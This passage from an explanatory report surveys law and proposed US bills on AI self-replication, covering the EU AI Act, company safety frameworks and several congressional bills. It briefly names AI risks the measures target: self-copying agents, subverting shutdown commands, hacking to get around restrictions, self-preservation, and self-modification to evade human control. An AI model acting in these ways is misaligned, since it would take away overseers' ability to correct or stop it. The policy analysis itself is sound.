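Boudry also supports the most important measure, a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the dispute doesn't affect it. Few legitimate businesses need an agent that copies itself without permission, so the ban would do little harm. Reviewing adapters and merged models would be far more expensive, since Hugging Face alone has more than 270,000 adapters. For measures like this, regulators would need an estimate of the costs and benefits, and neither side has provided one.

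### Present law and company rules

The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, has a recital that mentions models making copies of themselves, but recitals are introductory explanations and create no duties of their own. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which gives them a reason to test for self-replication. It doesn't require a person's approval before a system copies itself.

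Rana and Singh cite the Act and the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as examples of rules that focus on matters such as intended use, capability, human oversight and monitoring after release. They consider these rules necessary but say the rules don't identify when a single system becomes a population of agents that persist, change and undergo selection.

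AI companies also set rules for themselves. In the April 2025 version of its safety framework, OpenAI listed autonomous replication as an area for research rather than a risk with set capability thresholds. Anthropic has tested steps towards self-replication in contained conditions, according to Cadotte. Such tests protect people only if the company has decided what it will do when a model passes them.

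### Bills in Congress

Several bills in the US Congress would go further, but none of them has become law. The broadest is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with at least one of six "precursor" traits. Two of these traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), are the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

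Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists subverting shutdown commands and unauthorised cyberattacks as examples of dangerous capabilities, but doesn't mention self-replication. Neither account lists all six traits, so it's unclear whether self-replication is one of them. An agent that broke into servers to copy itself would presumably be illegal anyway because of the hacking trait. The bill would also forbid possessing a banned system, so it could apply to open models people had already downloaded.

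Casar says his bill with Sanders to ban AI superintelligence targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). The magazine *Reason* objects that the bill uses the term only once and never defines it, and that by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw models already in use.

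Another bill does name self-replication, along with self-awareness, ambition and self-preservation. *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, from the office of Rep. Sherman, describes a programme at NIST that would develop ways to monitor AI systems for these traits and prevent them. Sherman's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (June 2026) also proposed a statement that the government should work with AI companies on research to control these traits. The statement would express the opinion of Congress but would not require anyone to act.

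Two further bills concern variation. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would track how capable leading systems are becoming at doing AI research on their own, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the office of Rep. George Whitesides. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a programme to assess several risks, including whether systems might modify themselves to get around human control. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, this bill counts releasing an open-source system as deployment, so anyone who published a sufficiently large model would have to comply. The bill also calls for proposals to monitor hardware and cloud computing continuously. Such monitoring could cover open models even after release, because a downloaded model still needs a computer to run on.
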